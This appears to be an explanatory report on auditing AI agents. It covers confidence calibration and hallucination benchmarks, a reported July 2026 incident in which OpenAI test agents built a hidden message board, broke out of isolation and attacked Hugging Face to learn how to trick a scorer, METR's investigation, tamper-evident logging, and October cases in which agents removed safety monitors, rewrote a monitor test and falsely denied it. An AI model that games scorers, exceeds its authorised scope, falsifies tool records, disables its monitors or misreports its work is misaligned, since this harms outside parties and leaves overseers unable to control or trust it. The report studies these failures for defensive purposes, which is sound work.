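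In practice, a bigger problem is that the 95% is usually too high. If the true rate were 85%, the run would succeed about 4% of the time instead of 36%. Lin and colleagues found that an ECE of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers grew to between 0.36 and 0.53 over chains of four questions. In one of the four conditions, errors were weakly correlated, at a level barely distinguishable from zero, and overconfidence at single steps contributed about ten times as much to the calibration error as the correlation did. A team that wants a confidence value for a run should therefore compare estimates for whole runs with the outcomes of those runs, instead of multiplying the confidence values of single steps.

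### Guessing when the model doesn't know

An agent that lacks a fact can admit it or guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and models may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as:

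wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate leaves out correct answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 20 wrong and 2 partly right, and declines 18. Its rate is 20 / 40, or 50%, because it gave a wrong answer to half of the 40 questions it didn't get fully right. Only 20 of the 82 answers it gave, or about 24%, were wrong.

In autumn 2026 the rates differed widely between leading models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%, both at high effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. The Gemini figures come from a version of the test introduced in October, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so the comparison with Astra is approximate. That change alone is unlikely to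 explain the gap between 4% and 51%.

A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less. When one AI reliability benchmark was released, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 53%, but also a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining to answer, so it answered about 41% of all questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis (2025) blamed tests that don't penalize wrong answers, because they make guessing the best strategy.

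These rates suggest that the choice of model matters, and that a confidence field should accept "unknown" as a value. If the field accepts only numbers, an agent with no basis for an estimate still has to enter a number. The rates don't predict how often a refund agent would invent a policy, because the benchmark tests recall and a refund agent can look things up.

### Designing a confidence field

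A recorded confidence of "0.95" is almost useless by itself, because nobody can later work out whether it was right. The kettle agent's 95% might have referred to the payment going through, which it did, or to the customer's right to a refund, which didn't exist. A useful record has four parts.

| Part | Entry for the kettle refund |
|---|---|
| Value | 0.95 |
| How the software obtained it | Stated by the model in the message that requested the refund, with the versions of the model and prompt |
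| Claim | Order 4417 qualifies for a refund under the policy in force today |
| Later outcome | False; an accountant checked the order against the 2026 policy on 3 March |

The verdict in an Agent Execution Record already pairs a confidence score with a conclusion. The outcome is the hardest part to add, because somebody has to establish it days or months later. The harness can give each claim an identifier, so that the accountant's finding can be matched to the right one. The record should also name whoever decided the outcome.

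The shop also has to choose which outcomes to collect. Customers complain about wrong refusals but rarely about refunds they weren't owed, so relying on complaints alone would make the agent's approvals look more accurate than they are. Checking only low-confidence decisions would also give a biased picture. Staff can avoid both problems by checking a random sample of all decisions.

Suppose an accountant checks 200 randomly chosen refunds that the agent rated at 95% and finds that 140 were correct. The agent's true accuracy on such refunds is about 70%, give or take six points. A mistaken refund costs $60, and a manual check that reliably catches it costs $5. If the 95% rating were accurate, the expected loss on each unchecked refund would be $3, less than the price of a check. At 70%, the expected loss is $18, so the shop should check every one of these refunds until it has fixed the agent.

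## What the records showed in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they shared a server that supplied software packages. On 8 July they began using the server's folder names as a message board. They also reached the internet through the server, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

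The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw written reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

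### What the reasoning revealed

The agents' reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick an automatic scorer, as METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Their actions looked like an attempt to steal answers, because they downloaded private benchmark data from the site. But within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They believed, from a paper about ExploitGym, that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way.

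METR used a model to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. An agent could have several.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

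The model labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or past attempts as the main motive for about 30%. The 60% figure is rough because METR did not check the labels in detail, and because an agent may have sought past attempts to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI had not made the scorer check how agents obtained the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. An action log would not have revealed that agents mistakenly believed the scorer made this check. Without the agents' recorded reasoning, an investigator might have recommended hiding the answers better, which would have left the main motive in place.

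The reasoning also shows that agents knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. Clearer instructions may therefore do little to prevent this behavior, although they help when an agent has misunderstood its limits.

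Decisions not to act appear only in the reasoning. One agent recognised the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and did not take part. Another considered emailing a dataset's owner from a hacked account, asked the board for permission, and dropped the idea when a peer objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). METR searched every transcript for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. In an action log, these agents would look the same as agents that never considered it.

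Written reasoning can leave out what drove a decision, but there are reasons to give it some weight here. The agents seemed to assume that the scorer would not read it, and METR found no sign that they had manipulated it to fool the scorer. Other records also support the agents' claim that impossible tasks had pushed them towards cheating. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

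### How complete the records were

To estimate how much was missing, METR took 100 random messages from the board, excluding files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the author and the action | 93 |
| Found the likely author but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

METR concluded that the transcripts covered well over 95% of the agents responsible for the messages and a bit over 90% of their activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. Some transcripts ended early, and others had gaps because an agent's container, the isolated environment it worked in, had reverted to an earlier state and lost its recent history.

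The evidence was much less complete at first. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They traced 15 messages about the attack but identified the writers of only three. For the third visit, OpenAI ran one simple search for any agent that had interacted with the board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. METR learned only then that some agents had succeeded in falsifying tool calls. An auditor should be wary of a sample chosen by searching for known signs of trouble, because it can miss behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

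The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, which an OpenTelemetry span would have included. METR estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, spacing the steps between them evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160, this method would put step 120 at 10:10. But if step 110 took 25 minutes, step 120 would have happened at about 10:27. METR's checks found the estimates accurate in most cases, but an investigator would want exact times before deciding which of two agents had an idea first.

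Agents had also communicated on an older board, separate from the main one but on the same server. OpenAI cleared it as a side effect of rebuilding the server in early July. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff preserved the old server's storage, so the messages may survive there. METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild.

Connecting the attack to OpenAI required records from both companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after it was breached, and its investigation had found OpenAI's server name and the same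 storage account. Logs that keep account names, server addresses and a safe identifier for each credential make this kind of match possible.

### Relying on AI readers

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million, the set would contain about two billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to finish it. METR instead used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyze the transcripts, with roughly $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check.

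The AI readers made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a third case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with an innocent-looking description, and the AI reader's summary did not make the deception clear. When METR asked another AI reader to review the case, that reader suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

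METR found that Sol, which had also powered some of the attacking agents, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR noticed no lying in Sol's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected any. Having a model from another developer reread a sample would be a sensible check.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. A person can check the claim that an agent knew Hugging Face was off limits by opening the passage that shows it, but a claim that something never happened depends on the reader not having missed it. METR's early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. A later search for tampering caught many of them but still missed several that METR found by other means. The finding that no agent alerted a human is therefore somewhat less certain than the findings about what particular agents knew.

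### Limits on access and publication

OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators. This scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed only 30 direct excerpts of reasoning, so METR paraphrased the others.

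Before this investigation began, METR had listed what a thorough one would need. The table compares that list, as The Decoder summarises it, with the access METR reports.

| What METR wanted | What it had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | Transcripts covering a bit over 90% of activity on the board |
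| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data | Out of scope |

In online discussions, critics argued that an inquiry is not independent if its subject chooses the questions, supplies the evidence and can cut the text. They added that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident. Some also objected that the inquiry started too late, because agents had been improvising message boards since May.

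METR's report answers some of this. The investigators took no payment apart from the free credits, and they say they disclosed every OpenAI redaction that was important to their conclusions. They also say that OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data after their drafts described gaps. OpenAI cited intellectual property for many of the redactions and said that collecting everything METR requested would take substantially longer. It had withdrawn the research model from its own researchers as well.

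The critics are right about the causes, because nobody outside OpenAI had the research model needed to rerun an agent with one message removed and see whether it still joined the attack. METR also acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. The account of what the agents did is better supported, because it draws on a large body of raw records and Hugging Face published its own analysis.

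Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR reports that OpenAI told them to use only the specified weakness, but readers cannot judge how clear the wording was. After a later incident, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said in Fortune (2026) that current US transparency laws would not cover such events. He favoured expanding those laws over relying on voluntary disclosure.

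### Why OpenAI did not stop the agents

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack, according to its technical report.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | None described |
| 27 June | An alert showed agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue |
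| 5 July | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access to the package server | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | An alert showed unusual account activity | Staff began stopping runs at 17:37 |

In early July, the incident response leaders did not recognise the significance of the message board. Signs of hacking are less surprising in a hacking test, which may have made this harder. OpenAI was also focusing its monitoring of written reasoning on internal coding, so no monitor was reading the passages where these agents wrote that they were out of scope.

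The technical report lists no alert during the attack on Hugging Face itself. An alert arrived on 19 July, but staff did not begin stopping the runs until more than five and a half hours later. In that time, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 items from a store of passwords and keys.

OpenAI had left out many of its production safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It says its production filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe, and Auto-Review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. In preliminary experiments, using Codex's normal harness and instructions reduced the models' tendency to break into out-of-scope systems by more than 99%.

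The claim about the filters is not very informative about this incident, because ExploitGym requires hacking and the filters would presumably have flagged agents that followed the rules too. The Auto-Review result is more relevant because it concerns individual actions, but OpenAI's technical report does not give the number of runs or the false alarm rate.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of reasoning to training and evaluation. It is also adding sensors on the machines that run agents, a common set of records for account permissions and network activity, and decoys that raise an alert if an agent touches them. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule may help more than any new sensor, because in June staff had already connected the alert to the message board but let the run continue.

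### Protecting the record itself

About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained small-scale falsified tool calls. These were obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors use. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use different logs from the transcripts METR received, but neither document explains the difference.

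The finding weakens the assumption that the agent cannot control the software that produces the observed records in the kettle run. Records made outside the model are reliable only if that assumption holds.

The simplest defence is to store the log where the agent cannot write. Agents in the ExploitGym test edited log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts, which METR says a different mechanism had recorded. The store should accept new entries but refuse edits and deletions, and its administrator accounts should be separate from those of the systems the agent works on. The harness should send each entry immediately so that a container reset can't erase it.

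Separate recorders protect against false entries. If the shop's trace shows a $60 refund and the payment company's record shows $600, someone needs to investigate. Comparing reported calls with intercepted ones works the same way. The recorders should run on different machines under different accounts, or one break-in could compromise both.

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and the chain calculates each new fingerprint from the current entry and the previous fingerprint:

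fingerprint *n* = *H*(fingerprint *n* − 1, entry *n*)

Here is a chain for three entries from the kettle run. Instead of a real hash function, it uses a toy rule that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The starting fingerprint is 0.

| Entry | Value | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Days since delivery | 41 | 31 × 0 + 41 = 41 | 041 |
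| 2. Year of the policy opened | 2024 | 31 × 41 + 2024 = 3295 | 295 |
| 3. Refund in dollars | 60 | 31 × 295 + 60 = 9205 | 205 |

Suppose someone changes the policy year to 2026 to hide the mistake. The second fingerprint should now be 297, which does not match the stored 295. If the forger replaces the 295 too, the third fingerprint should be 267 instead of 205. A forger who can edit the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint, so the shop has to keep a copy of the last one somewhere else. An auditor who compares 267 with the saved 205 will know the log has changed.

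The toy rule is easy to cheat, because changing the refund to $998 as well would bring the last fingerprint back to 205. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that give the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

Even with a strong function, a chain proves only that the entries still match the saved fingerprint, not that they were true. If an agent falsifies a tool result before the harness records it, the false result gets a valid fingerprint. An action that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the chain. Someone could delete the third entry and leave a valid two-entry chain ending in 295, which the shop would detect only by checking the saved 205. If the shop saves the latest fingerprint once an hour, a forger can rewrite up to an hour of entries undetected. The chain can't restore the original text, so the shop still needs a backup.

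The agents had a related problem on their message board, where anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began adding cryptographic signatures, which show that the holder of a particular secret key wrote a message. METR counted 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. But nothing independently established who held each key, and one agent appears to have acted on a signature without checking it. A company's log likewise needs a trustworthy source for the keys or saved fingerprints, and someone who checks them.

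The shop should start with separate storage, because it prevents most tampering by an agent and costs little. Adding a hash chain is useful if the shop later has to convince someone who doesn't trust its administrators.

### A false denial in October

In one of the two cases OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, an agent's report contradicted the record of its work. A user had asked an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to move a program to a new setup by copying a reference version. Another agent had told it never to disable the safety monitor. But when it passed the work to a subagent, it weakened the instruction to keeping monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code. Help Net Security reports that both agents then took the weaker wording as permission to remove the monitor.

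The agent told the user that the work was finished and did not mention the monitor. The user then asked directly whether the agent had removed the monitor. The agent's reply included "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it", according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. OpenAI calls the denial false, though the word "enabled" might suggest that the agent thought the monitor was inactive. Comparing the code before and after the change can show, without relying on the agent's answer, whether the monitor was removed.

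The other October case would have been harder to catch by checking the agent's statements. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates it to 3 October. An agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol had been told not to post on Slack, a workplace messaging service, while searching it. The agent used that instruction as a reason to suppress safety alerts, and its subagent emptied the alerts' recipient lists.

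| Agent | Report to the user | Record of the work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | It had not removed an enabled monitor | The monitor was gone |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | It had sent no messages | The alert lists were empty |

Sol's statement was apparently true, so a program that only compared claims with logs would have accepted it. To catch the omission, the program would also have to look for important changes the agent did not report, such as any edit to a monitoring setting.

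The Astra agents also replaced the test that required a monitor with one that required there to be no monitor, according to Help Net Security. Anyone who then looked only at the test results would have seen a pass. Companies should keep tests of their safety systems where the agent can't edit them. They can also compare a list of running programs with a list of those sending monitoring data. This would help with several other cases OpenAI found, in which the agent was still monitored but the new deployment it launched was not.

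OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour. It plans to rerun them from the same point to learn whether they tend to avoid monitoring in particular or failed to understand why it mattered.
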